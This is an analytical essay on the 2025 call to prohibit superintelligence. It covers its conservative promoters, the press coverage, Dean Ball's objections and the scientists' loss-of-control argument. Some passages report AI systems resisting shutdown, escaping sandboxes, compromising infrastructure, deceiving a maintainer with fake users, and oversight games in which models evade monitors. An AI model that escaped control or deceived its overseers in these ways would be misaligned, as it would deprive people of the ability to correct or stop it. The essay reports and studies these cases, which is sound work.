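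Tegmark quoted both possibilities and kept Altman's "my guess", although between them he asked how the first one sounded as a future for our children. He then said that Altman wanted people to merge with machines. Altman did call a merge "probably our best-case scenario", but he was recommending it as a way to avoid the outcome Tegmark fears. Altman argued that two species which both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it would be better to be on one team.

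Tegmark left out how loosely Altman used the word "merge". It could mean electrodes in the brain, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". Altman thought the merge had already begun. He wrote that phones tell people what to do and social media determines how they feel, and admitted that he had become badly addicted to the internet himself and missed having an attention span. Much of this resembles Allen's *Dark Aeon*, which also dates the merger of people and machines from the smartphone. They were describing the same process, though Allen regards it as a catastrophe and Altman thought it was the best available option.

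Tegmark told Beck that the average listener had never been asked about merging with machines, and Beck agreed that nobody had. That complaint is fair, since Altman did not suggest in his essay that the public might refuse. He wrote that the process "probably cannot be stopped" and that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces were all going to happen unless humanity destroyed itself first. Tegmark then invoked 1776 and talked about someone forcing his son Leo to merge, though the essay does not mention force. Beck said Altman believed he was creating God, but Altman did not write that in the essay either. The closest he came was to suggest that an AI might think the differences between humans and bonobos barely worth discussing.

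Altman ended by asking the whole world to take the matter much more seriously, and wrote that worldwide coordination "doesn't happen quickly, and we need it for this". That request would have suited Tegmark well. Quoting it would have shown Altman supporting the statement's side, or at least saying something awkward for his own company, and would have undermined any portrayal of him as a villain.

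People who share little else with Beck have also used the passage. The Nation (2026), a left-wing American magazine, compared it with Altman's more recent assurance that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not "entities to replace them". The magazine was sceptical of the change, as Tegmark had been. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* compared Altman's single team of humans and machines to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet. Altman has not entirely dropped the idea that Tegmark brought up. His company Merge Labs works on linking brains to computers, and The Debrief returned to the essay in an article about the company.

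The statement's proposed ban on superintelligence would not stop Merge Labs, because it does not cover brain implants. It would take away Altman's main argument for them, since people have less reason to merge with a superhuman machine if nobody is allowed to build one, but no one on Beck's programme made that connection. A listener could easily have signed believing that the petition was against cyborgs, and the headline on Beck's own website, which used the phrase "cyborg replacements", encouraged that reading.

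### Tegmark's case and the press release

FLI issued a press release the same day for a general readership, with a different emphasis. It does not mention merging with machines, 1776 or corporate welfare. Hardin, who wrote the release, gave a good deal of space to the benefits of AI, including Bengio on solutions to "major global challenges" and several signers on curing disease. The release also expresses hope for a "pro-human AI renaissance". Tegmark mentioned controllable tools to Beck only in passing, while distinguishing ordinary competition with China from a race to superintelligence, and it was Beck who offered the reassurance that AI was a tool.

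Both versions centre on Anthony Aguirre's complaint that the developers never asked humanity's permission. Tegmark told Beck's audience that the decision shouldn't belong to "dudes in San Francisco, who had too much Red Bull", and that the companies were shoving the technology down people's throats. He was making Aguirre's point in the language of talk radio, which wasn't dishonest, since campaigners who want signatures from different groups have to talk to them differently.

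FLI's release advertised "overwhelming support for robust regulation", but Tegmark took care not to ask Beck's listeners to like regulation. He talked about safety standards, allowed that people could argue about how efficient the FDA was, and presented the absence of rules as a favour to one industry. For an audience that dislikes both bureaucrats and subsidies, this reverses the usual argument by treating leaving AI companies alone as a government handout.

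The larger omission was the technical argument. Bengio said in the release that scientists must work out how to design systems incapable of harming people, "whether through misalignment or malicious use". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Tegmark told Beck that superintelligence was something "we lose control over" and that it might wipe out humanity, but he never explained why people would lose control, and neither man defined superintelligence. Tegmark could have made the scientific case in a few seconds by repeating what he had told The Epoch Times, another conservative outlet, in June, when he said that researchers were much closer to knowing how to build such systems than how to control them (*Max Tegmark*, 2025).

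Beck's regular listeners had heard more of the explanation in the spring, from Daniel Kokotajlo and from Beck's own segment on the shutdown test. Newcomers heard the conclusion without the reasoning. On air, Tegmark said that superintelligence would "maybe" wipe out humanity, but the summary above the transcript on the programme's website states without qualification that it cannot be controlled and "WILL take power if we create it".

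### The thalidomide figure

Tegmark's example of a drug disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries prescribed for morning sickness around 1960. He said it had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs, and that the resulting anger led to safety standards for medicines.

The number of births affected by thalidomide is usually put at 17 in the United States and a little over 10,000 worldwide. The American number was low because the drug never went on sale there. Frances Kelsey, a medical reviewer at the FDA, received the application in 1960 and was not satisfied with the evidence that the drug was safe. She kept asking the manufacturer for more until reports of birth defects arrived from Europe and the company withdrew the application. Some of the American mothers had obtained the drug abroad. Others took samples that the company had given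 to more than a thousand doctors to try on their patients, which the law then allowed with very little supervision.

So Tegmark was wrong about the size of the harm by a factor of several thousand, and he also had the order of events wrong. A 1938 law already required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. Congress passed that law after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and that disaster is the one that fits his account of tragedy followed by regulation. Thalidomide did lead to tougher rules in 1962, when Congress required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe, but Congress acted largely because it had seen a catastrophe in other countries and learned how narrowly America had avoided one.

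The true story would have supported Tegmark's case better. The statement asks for proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence, and Kelsey is one of the best examples of an official who insisted on proof beforehand and turned out to be right. In Tegmark's version, the rules came only after babies had been harmed. That is a poor model for superintelligence, because he says it might leave no one to write the rules.

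Beck did not question the number. In its article on the interview, Blaze Media (2025) dropped the word "American" but kept "over 100,000 severe birth defects", which is about ten times the worldwide total. The article also says that the government began to regulate the industry only after banning the drug.

### How other conservative outlets covered it

Apart from the broadcasts themselves, the same Blaze article is the fullest account of the statement from a conservative outlet, but it never quotes the statement or calls it a prohibition. It describes a petition "aimed at holding AI developers accountable", which is vague enough to cover laws much milder than the prohibition Beck had read out twice. The writer reduces the interview to four ways of resisting "the AI overlords": reject the myth that AI is inevitable, choose control over chaos, call for government regulation, and speak up.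 The third uses a phrase that Tegmark had carefully avoided.

The writer also added a political argument unlike anything Beck or Tegmark said in the interview. According to the article, the United States is "finally back on top as a global superpower thanks to President Trump" and therefore has no interest in losing control to a machine. This plays down the conflict between the petition and Trump's administration, which was trying to remove limits on AI development, and lets a loyal reader support the petition without feeling that it is aimed at the president.

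A feature in Blaze Media's quarterly magazine divides the "AI war" into a material theatre and a spiritual one. It puts water, electricity and jobs in the material theatre, and superintelligence in the spiritual one, as a question of whether people are creating a god. For the Blaze's readers, superintelligence is closer to idolatry than to the engineering problem AI researchers would consider it. This may be why Beck could ask for a ban with so little discussion of how the machines work.

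Turning Point USA, the youth organisation, covered the statement in a much cooler tone. Its short news item quoted the statement in full, along with the preamble's list of dangers from economic obsolescence to extinction, and neither endorsed nor criticised it. The item named Wozniak, Branson, Bengio and Hinton first and put Bannon and Beck further down, between Rice and the British royals. A student who read only that item would have understood what the signers wanted more accurately than a reader of the Blaze article, but would have had less reason to care about it.

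Jan Jekielek of the Epoch Times interviewed Tegmark at length in June, more than four months before the launch, so conservative audiences had already heard from him by the time he reached Bannon and Beck. It is unclear whether the Epoch Times, Fox News or Breitbart gave the statement itself much attention.

General news organisations focused more on who had signed. Reuters led with Bannon and Beck, with Dastin's headline referring to "right-wing media figures". The Associated Press opened with Prince Harry and Meghan, although O'Brien (2025) immediately added that the letter was aimed at Google, OpenAI and Meta. Five days later, The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), a public-radio interview with Tegmark, introduced the signers as Nobel laureates and celebrities. Each outlet picked the names its audience would find most surprising or impressive,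 much as Beck had done when he skipped the scientists and spent longer on Harari.

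## Did the commentators and the scientists mean the same thing by loss of control?

Glenn Beck mostly meant the same thing by loss of control as the scientists did, but Steve Bannon usually meant something else. The scientists fear that people will build AI more capable than themselves and be unable to correct or stop it. Beck had made most of that argument on air by the summer of 2025, although he left much of it out when he asked listeners to sign the statement. Bannon's complaint was usually that no government restrains the AI companies or that technology will change what human beings are. Both men could still sign the same sentence as the scientists because they all oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, though they would probably disagree about what should end the ban.

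### The scientists' argument

The case for fearing loss of control has four premises:

1. Companies are trying to build systems that outthink people in every domain.
2. Nobody knows how to make such systems reliably do what people want.
3. A system that is more capable than people and has other aims could resist correction.
4. The result could be permanent.

In the statement's preamble, the Future of Life Institute notes that many leading developers say they aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. Yoshua Bengio forecast more modestly in Hardin's press release that the most advanced systems could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". He said scientists must first work out how to make AI "fundamentally incapable of harming people". He evidently thinks they might succeed, since he describes this as the way to "safely advance toward superintelligence".

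At a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton explained that control is difficult because "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) connects this to the way companies train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This rewards the model for pleasing the raters, and a model that had learned only to please them could look just like one that had adopted their goals.

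Stuart Russell has long used a robot that fetches coffee to show why a machine might resist correction. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it doesn't value its life or resent its owner. The same is true of almost any other goal. Whether the robot succeeds depends on how capable it is. Hinton compared people supervising superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an adult, and said that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. The comparison is suggestive, but developers have an advantage over the five-year-old because they build the system and can copy it, inspect it and run it thousands of times before they release it.

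The danger would be permanent because a system that can prevent one correction can presumably prevent the next. In the press release, Russell again cited the developers, describing superintelligence as a technology that they say has "a significant chance to cause human extinction". But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers the risk negligible.

### Can weaker AI supervise stronger AI?

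Many developers hope to get around the problem with a chain of supervisors. People would check one AI system, that system would check a slightly stronger one, and so on up to superintelligence. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), Max Tegmark's group at MIT tried to calculate how often this would work. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". In one game, the Houdini hid a malicious flaw in a computer program and the Guard had to spot it. In another, the Houdini played an AI trying to escape from a fictional company. The other two were a debate before a judge and the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify a secret killer.

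The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. They then estimated how the best possible chain of supervisors would do against a system 400 points above the first Guard. It would succeed an estimated 9.4% of the time in the escape game, 10.0% with the hidden flaws, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in the debate, where a judge tossing a coin would be right half the time. The estimates fell further against stronger systems.

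These are poor odds, but some of the paper's results are more encouraging for developers. In three of the games, extra intelligence helped the Guard more than it helped the Houdini, and under some conditions a chain of small steps worked far better than a single large one. The games were also simple, and the researchers had told the models to be deceptive, so the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. The paper supports the premise that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, but not the claim on Beck's website that it "cannot be controlled".

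Engels and colleagues also offer a formula for the risk of permanent loss of control. If each new generation of AI carries a probability *p* of such a loss, the chance of still being in control after *n* generations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10%, that chance drops below half after seven generations. A company might persuade itself to accept such a risk once, but staying in the race would require accepting it repeatedly. The formula assumes that the risk stays constant, but better methods could reduce it.

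### Beck and Bannon, premise by premise

Bannon and Beck both accept that companies are trying to build machines that outthink people. Their evidence, like the scientists', is what executives say. Bannon usually talks about AGI and Beck about superintelligence, but the difference matters little for this claim.

The commentators and the scientists differ over why nobody controls the technology. Beck had given his listeners Daniel Kokotajlo's explanation in the spring of 2025, but in October he asserted the danger without explaining it. Bannon's complaint about companies without guardrails suggests that controls exist and someone should impose them. The scientists are saying that nobody has invented the necessary safeguards, so a government can't order companies to install them.

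Beck came closest to the scientists when he asked how anyone would unplug a data centre that was running the nation's defences. His October warning about people's minds weakening differed from Russell's argument because it described people who never try to stop the machine, rather than people who try and fail. Some AI researchers share this worry and call it gradual disempowerment. The fear is reasonable, but this could happen without superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence would not prevent it. In interviews before the statement, Bannon made a case that did not depend on a machine resisting anyone.

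Both men also think the damage would last. Beck said that losing control would be the end of humanity, but didn't explain why people couldn't recover. It is clearer why the damage Bannon fears from gene editing would last, because gene-edited children could pass the changes on to their own children. But that would be a loss of control over human nature, which could happen even if people kept perfect control of their machines.

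Tegmark encouraged listeners to treat these meanings as the same. On Glenn Beck's programme, his cloning example was about losing "control of our species", and soon afterwards he spoke of losing control of superintelligence. Beck then imagined China's leaders thinking "we'll lose control of our own country". He added that superintelligence "will be running everything", which is what the scientists mean by loss of control, although the words about the country sound like a nationalist's fear of foreign domination.

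### The other signers

The table compares Beck and Bannon with three signers who commented in FLI's press release. "Matches" means the signer made the scientists' claim and gave some evidence for it, and "asserted" means the signer made the claim without giving evidence. Susan Rice signed but has no comment in the release, so Jon Wolfsthal, who also served on the National Security Council, represents the security officials.

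| Signer | Companies are building it | Nobody knows how to control it | It could resist correction | The result could be permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn Beck | Matches | Matches in the spring, asserted in October | Matches | Asserted |
| Steve Bannon | Matches, mostly for AGI | Different meaning: nobody regulates the companies | Not mentioned | Different meaning: lasting changes to human beings |
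| Johnnie Moore | Implied | Asserted | Implied by "autonomous" | Not mentioned |
| Prince Harry | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Asserted: "no second chance" |
| Jon Wolfsthal | Implied, for AGI | Asserted | Asserted: AI might "escape human control" | Not mentioned |

The gaps don't prove much, because most of these comments are only a few sentences long. Moore, the evangelical leader, is closer to the scientists than Bannon is. He objects to machines "that nobody knows how to control", which is almost word for word the scientists' second premise. But he also calls creating them "immoral" and "completely unnecessary", and better engineering would not answer either objection. Wolfsthal reasons like an arms-control official. He says developers and their funders must know the technology can't escape human control before they unleash it, which puts the burden of proof on them.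 Prince Harry wants AI to "serve humanity, not replace it" and values steering it wisely over moving fast, a position almost anyone could agree with, including the head of an AI company.

Other signers went further than the scientists or meant something else. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power people could neither understand nor control. If so, no scientific consensus could ever satisfy the statement's first condition, and the ban would be permanent. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt said the companies use "superintelligence" to mean AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads". He was describing a harmful chatbot, which the companies could build without approaching what the statement would prohibit.

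### An overlapping consensus?

The political philosopher John Rawls used "overlapping consensus" to mean agreement among people with different religious and moral beliefs who each find reasons within those beliefs to support the same principles. He contrasted it with a truce, which people keep only while it suits them. A shared slogan is weaker than both, because the people repeating it may not want the same thing. Rawls was writing about the basic rules of a society, but the distinction is also useful for a one-sentence petition.

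Some signers knew they were overlooking differences. thezvi reports that Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent advocate of halting superintelligence, would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel over small differences. thezvi felt the same way, and he also doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe. He wants the risk of disaster to be very low but not zero. This test is more lenient than Fry's, and the statement does not say which is right.

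Suppose a single company owns a superintelligence, and scientists broadly agree the company can correct it, direct it and switch it off. The statement requires development to be done "safely and controllably" but does not say who should have control. Russell's published comment asks only for adequate safety measures, so he could accept this machine if the public did. Wolfsthal could too, because his stated worry is that the technology will escape human control. Bengio's comment sets a stricter test. He also wants AI that cannot harm people through "malicious use", and he wants the public to have a much stronger say, so he would need to know what stopped the company from misusing it.

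Bannon would have more reason to fear this machine than most of those that worry the scientists, because he objects to AI "driven by four people" and a single company would control this one. Making superintelligence controllable solves the scientists' problem but makes his worse. Beck would probably object too, unless he trusted the owner more than he trusts OpenAI. Moore could no longer argue that the machine was dangerous, but he could still call it immoral.

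All of them could still use the second condition, "strong public buy-in". Bannon could tell his audience to withhold support, and if enough people agreed, the ban would stay. The statement contains no rule against monopoly, so it protects his interest in controlling the companies only as long as he can win the argument with the public.

FLI promotes an answer to Bannon's fear alongside Hardin's release. In the study *Control Inversion*, Anthony Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". On this view, a company that built superintelligence would not rule anyone for long, because the superintelligence would soon control the company too. If Aguirre is right, Bannon and the scientists fear the same event, but Bannon is wrong about who would end up in power. Aguirre's argument depends on the control problem remaining unsolved, however, so it does not address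 the case above.

Suppose that a superintelligence is safe, that the public strongly supports it, and that people use it to redesign human biology with brain implants, edited embryos and much longer lives. This would meet both of the statement's conditions, so the statement would no longer prohibit anything. Russell and Wolfsthal gave no reason in their comments to object. Bengio could accept it too, if "safe" includes safety for the people whose bodies change. Prince Harry would have to decide whether using AI to redesign people serves them or replaces them.

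Bannon could not accept it, because it is the future of chips and designer babies that he had warned the Harvard students about. This future frightens him so much because it would be popular, and the more neighbours accept the technology, the harder it is to refuse. The second condition would therefore work against him here, although it might protect him from the single company. Joe Allen, who considers a greater-than-human mind blasphemous, would reject the machine in both cases, whatever its use.

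Beck's position is harder to predict. He and Tegmark had complained that nobody asked the public about merging with machines, but in this case the public has been asked and has said yes. Even a large majority in favour doesn't show that any particular child or parent has agreed, so Beck could reasonably insist on individual consent, which the statement does not mention.

The signers therefore agree, for different reasons, that superintelligence should be prohibited for now, though comments like Gordon-Levitt's show that some of them were closer to sharing a slogan than a reasoned position. They do not agree on when the prohibition should end. The scientists chose the first condition, broad scientific consensus on safety and control, because meeting it would resolve their objections. Bannon's deepest objections would remain even if the second condition, strong public buy-in, were met as well.

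### The evidence from 2026

Both cases assume that superintelligence has become controllable, but during 2026 even the leading companies had trouble containing weaker systems. That summer, during internal cybersecurity tests with some safeguards reduced, OpenAI's models broke out of the environment meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being told to target it, the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

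A second failure came on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web during training but found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) counts this as the company's second halt in three months. The pause ended on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its most advanced training now has no access to the live internet, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

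In September 2026 OpenAI could still switch its models off, which answers Beck's question about who would pull the plug, so this was not loss of control in the scientists' sense. But the company failed to predict what its model could do. Its written safety argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. This failure fits the scientists' account better than Bannon's, because the company had guardrails and the model got past them. Bannon could correctly reply that OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to start again.

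The episode also shows that the statement's first condition is far from being met. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe, which regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for AI and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. If a leading developer can't yet make a rigorous case for training its current models, scientists are unlikely to agree soon that superintelligence can be built safely.

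Paul Christiano warned of an AI takeover at the same lectures in Toronto where Hinton spoke. He helped invent the method of training AI systems on people's ratings, and in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and are in control, so that Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Even if nobody died, he said, it would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination", which Bannon could have said in the same words on *War Room*.

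The coin-flip estimate is one expert's judgement, not an experimental result, but it is hard to dismiss as marketing, as Daron Acemoğlu dismissed many of the industry's warnings. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano's statement that the industry, "including OpenAI", is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will find the solution as they become more capable.

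Christiano also discussed an AI system that worked around the people in its way. As Field recounts, the UK AI Security Institute set a challenge for an agent based on Anthropic's Claude, and the agent posted malicious code to a public software project. It then invented fake users to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. The test ran without the model's usual cyber safeguards, and the institute says no harm resulted. But the agent was deceiving a person who could have stopped it, which is closer to the scientists' third premise than Palisade's shutdown test was.

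He expects a more capable system to do the same thing to governments. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he says that such a system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people would not know whether the trouble came from AI, from a tech company abusing AI or from "a government abusing AI". Bannon's listeners have heard for years that the companies are to blame and that the authorities can't be trusted. In such a crisis, they might blame Sam Altman for something a machine was doing, or mistake an emergency shutdown for a seizure of power and resist it.

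## How did the tech right answer the call for a prohibition?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, gave the most careful answer. He argued that a ban on superintelligence would also outlaw useful AI and would end up giving some government-approved group a monopoly on the most powerful systems. Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the administration's leading voices on AI, attacked warnings about AI in general but do not appear to have answered the statement itself. None of the four seems to have replied to Steve Bannon or Glenn Beck by name.

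### First reactions

Ball had worked in the White House science office, which Kratsios directs, and helped write America's AI Action Plan, the administration's main strategy for the technology. After leaving, he joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), Ball thought the statement counterproductive and silly. People could sign it comfortably because it left out enforcement, and Ball thought any real policy to carry it out "would not feel nice to sign".

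The statement praises AI tools and would prohibit only superintelligence, so Krishnan's label, "Stop AI", does not fit it. As thezvi points out, Krishnan has said he doesn't expect even AGI any time soon, and if he is right, a ban on superintelligence would stop very little for years. The label makes more sense as a prediction of what legislators would do with the idea, and Ball gave the argument for that prediction.

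Think tanks objected on economic grounds. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), summarises an article by Daniel Castro, who argued that proposals for a ban rest on speculation and would halt scientific progress. He preferred monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems. ITIF favours rapid innovation but isn't clearly part of the right. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank that is clearly on the right, published an article titled "AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress".

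By September 2026, when AEI's James Pethokoukis returned to the subject, some campaigners wanted a permanent ban. *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (Pethokoukis, 2026) attributes such demands to an aversion, found "across the political spectrum", to the risk and disruption that come with market capitalism. That explanation fits Bannon fairly well, but not Beck, who was building an AI system of his own, or Geoffrey Hinton, who spent decades making the technology work. AEI's publications also differed on the question. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, which AEI published the same month, accepts a slowdown as an option if China shows restraint too.

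### Ball's argument

Ball offered to discuss the statement live with Max Tegmark, and late in 2025 they met on Doom Debates, a podcast about the risk of catastrophe from AI. The host, Shapira, published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

Ball argued first that Congress would need a statute defining superintelligence to ban it, and that any workable definition would also cover systems people want. He also argued that no one could establish that a superintelligence was safe by reasoning alone, because researchers would have to build at least large parts of one and test them in confinement. A government that banned the technology until someone proved it safe would therefore have to let an approved group do the forbidden work. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as part of a global cartel of governments, which Ball thought could itself be dangerous.

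Ball illustrated the trouble with definitions by describing a future model he called GPT-7. It would have largely solved mathematics and compressed a century of science into a decade or less. It would write better code and reason better about law than any person, and it would speed up AI research. Ball guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 and would not pose the dangers Tegmark fears. He said that, in practice, a ban would mean lawmakers tolerated GPT-6 and then became alarmed by GPT-7.

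### Does a law need a definition?

Tegmark answered by dropping the definition and suggesting that a regulator could instead list the harms society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government. Each company would have to show that its system would not cause them, and independent experts with no financial stake would judge the evidence. He cited nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

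Ball replied that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime, and remarked at the end of the debate that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. He had a point. Tegmark's scheme could work as a ban on superintelligence, since he expects that no company could yet make the case for building it. But the scheme leaves the decision to independent experts and omits the statement's second condition, "strong public buy-in", which is the condition Bannon has most reason to care about.

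Ball also doubted that the scheme would work. He said aviation regulators ask manufacturers for many small assurances, down to the chemistry of the turbine blades, rather than proof that a plane will never crash. Nobody knows what the equivalent assurances would be for a system that can do almost anything. The reactor example has the same weakness. Engineers can estimate the odds of a meltdown because they know how pumps and valves fail, but AI researchers have no comparable account of how a model fails. A strict standard would therefore be impossible to meet for now, which Tegmark would be content with but Ball would consider a ban.

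Tegmark wanted to treat AI like medicines, so he and Ball also argued about the Food and Drug Administration. Ball would still have drugs tested before people take them, but he thinks the agency shows how regulation locks in old assumptions. It judges a drug by average results across a large population, which suits diseases that are the same in everyone. Many cancers differ between patients and may need treatments made for one person, but an industry has grown up around the existing trials and wants to keep them. Computers and the internet developed without such a regulator, and Ball wanted to treat AI more like them. When Tegmark repeated his line that America regulates sandwiches more than superintelligence, Ball replied that inspectors check the restaurant but not its computers.

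Ball also made a more political objection. He said he wouldn't worry much if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected all nine justices to say no. But he argued that a real regulator would hear from unions and other interests, who would ask whether the model might eliminate jobs. Businesses threatened by AI could then use a safety law to block models that were useful but not dangerous. He predicted that many of the signers in FLI's alliance had "a much more nebulous set of concerns" than Tegmark did.

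Tegmark agreed completely, and his account of the signers supported Ball's prediction. He said Mike Mullen, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had been thinking about loss of control as a national security threat. Signers "from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders" feared that superintelligence would leave American workers living on handouts, he said, and religious leaders objected to atheists building a new god. If Bannon's allies had seats on Tegmark's regulator, they might well vote against an otherwise harmless model because it would put a million clerks out of work.

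Tegmark mentioned Bannon twice, but Ball did not discuss him. Ball came closest to answering a nationalist commentator when he responded to Matt Walsh, a conservative broadcaster who had predicted that AI would destroy five million jobs in ten years. Ball called that "an extremely optimistic scenario", because the American economy normally creates and destroys millions of jobs every year. His arithmetic is sound for the country as a whole, but it wouldn't satisfy Bannon, who objects to which people lose their jobs and who profits.

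Other defenders of the statement thought it was too early to ask for a definition. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can first declare a shared aim, so that everyone knows how many others hold it, and work out the policy afterwards. Tegmark compared the statement with early demands to end child labour, whose supporters had not yet defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. That is true, but it concerns how to work out the policy and doesn't show that people should wait to declare their aim.

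We can check Ball's claim about definitions against a 2026 bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in which Sanders and Casar offer two alternative definitions of the technology they would prohibit. The first covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Ball's GPT-7 would fall under it, and a prosecutor could argue that existing models do too. The second covers systems capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the government, which is close to the list of harms that Tegmark proposed. The bill shows that legislators can write a narrower definition than Ball allowed, but it also includes a very broad one, as he predicted. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator was operating, which makes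 Krishnan's label more plausible than it seemed in October 2025.

### "Until proven safe"

In the exchange on X that thezvi recorded, Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition for lifting the ban because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised. He had assumed the "until" clause was a compromise meant to win over people like Ball. thezvi read the clause the same way, and suspected that Ball was wrong about himself and would have found something else to criticise in a permanent ban.

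Ball's position is more consistent than it sounds. A temporary ban can end only if someone studies how to build superintelligence safely, which would require an approved group and give it a monopoly. A permanent ban doesn't require that work, so Ball's objection doesn't apply to it. Oddly, this means Ball would have had less to say against Joe Allen, who thinks making such a mind is blasphemous whatever the safeguards, than against Yoshua Bengio, who hopes to see it done safely one day.

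The step from testing to monopoly is the weakest in Ball's argument. Much research on control, including the oversight games that Tegmark's group ran at MIT, uses existing models, and a ban on superintelligence need not affect it. Simeon, another participant in the exchange, observed that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without concentrating power in one body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that countries halt dangerous advances while people keep the safe applications they already have. During such a halt, nobody would be building superintelligence, with or without a licence. Ball could answer that somebody must still police the agreement and that somebody must eventually be the first to build superintelligence. Those are real problems, but smaller ones than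 a global cartel with its own superintelligence.

thezvi's main complaint was about the alternative. As he understood Ball and Krishnan, the world must either build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible or submit to a global organisation with almost unchecked power. He didn't accept that these were the only choices. He also turned Ball's test around and asked whether a policy of building superintelligence at the first opportunity would feel nice to sign. Ball had compared the statement with the worst way of enforcing it, and had not held the race between companies to the same standard.

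Ball most feared concentrated power. Asked for his nightmare, he put tyranny ahead of losing to China. He described a state in which a few people rule because they control the decisive technology, with a protected middle class living off its legal privileges and a large underclass below. He said licensing would make this more likely. Wiblin, who interviewed him for another podcast, reports that Ball also worries about AI companies growing to "$50 trillion market caps". Bannon fears nearly the same future but blames the companies, whereas Ball thinks the government would create the monopoly. Neither appears to have taken up this disagreement with the other.

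### Liability and extinction

Ball proposed relying on ordinary liability law instead of prior approval. He said a company should be free to release a new technology as long as it is not reckless or grossly negligent, and people injured by the product can sue. Courts would decide the first cases, industry would turn the lessons into standards, and governments would eventually write those standards into law.

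Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that liability is useless in that case, and added that it works badly for most rare catastrophes because the damage can exceed the company's assets. If someone used a model to start a pandemic that cost $100 trillion, the victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still recover only a small part of their losses. He agreed that such risks are a classic reason for governments to act in advance.

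Ball disagreed with Tegmark about which catastrophes are plausible enough to act on. He takes biological weapons and large cyberattacks seriously, and would block them in the physical world where possible, for example by requiring DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences. But he said nobody had given a persuasive account of how extinction would happen.

In a longer transcript of the same debate (Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*), he applies this test to himself. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, because he doubted that the next models could help make weapons. He said at the time that a model capable of deliberate reasoning would change his mind. Soon afterwards OpenAI released o1, which reasoned in that way and was much better at biology and hacking. A year later he supported a narrower California law, SB 53. He told Tegmark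 that if credible researchers turned the fear of extinction into a concrete test of a model's behaviour, the companies would probably run it without a law.

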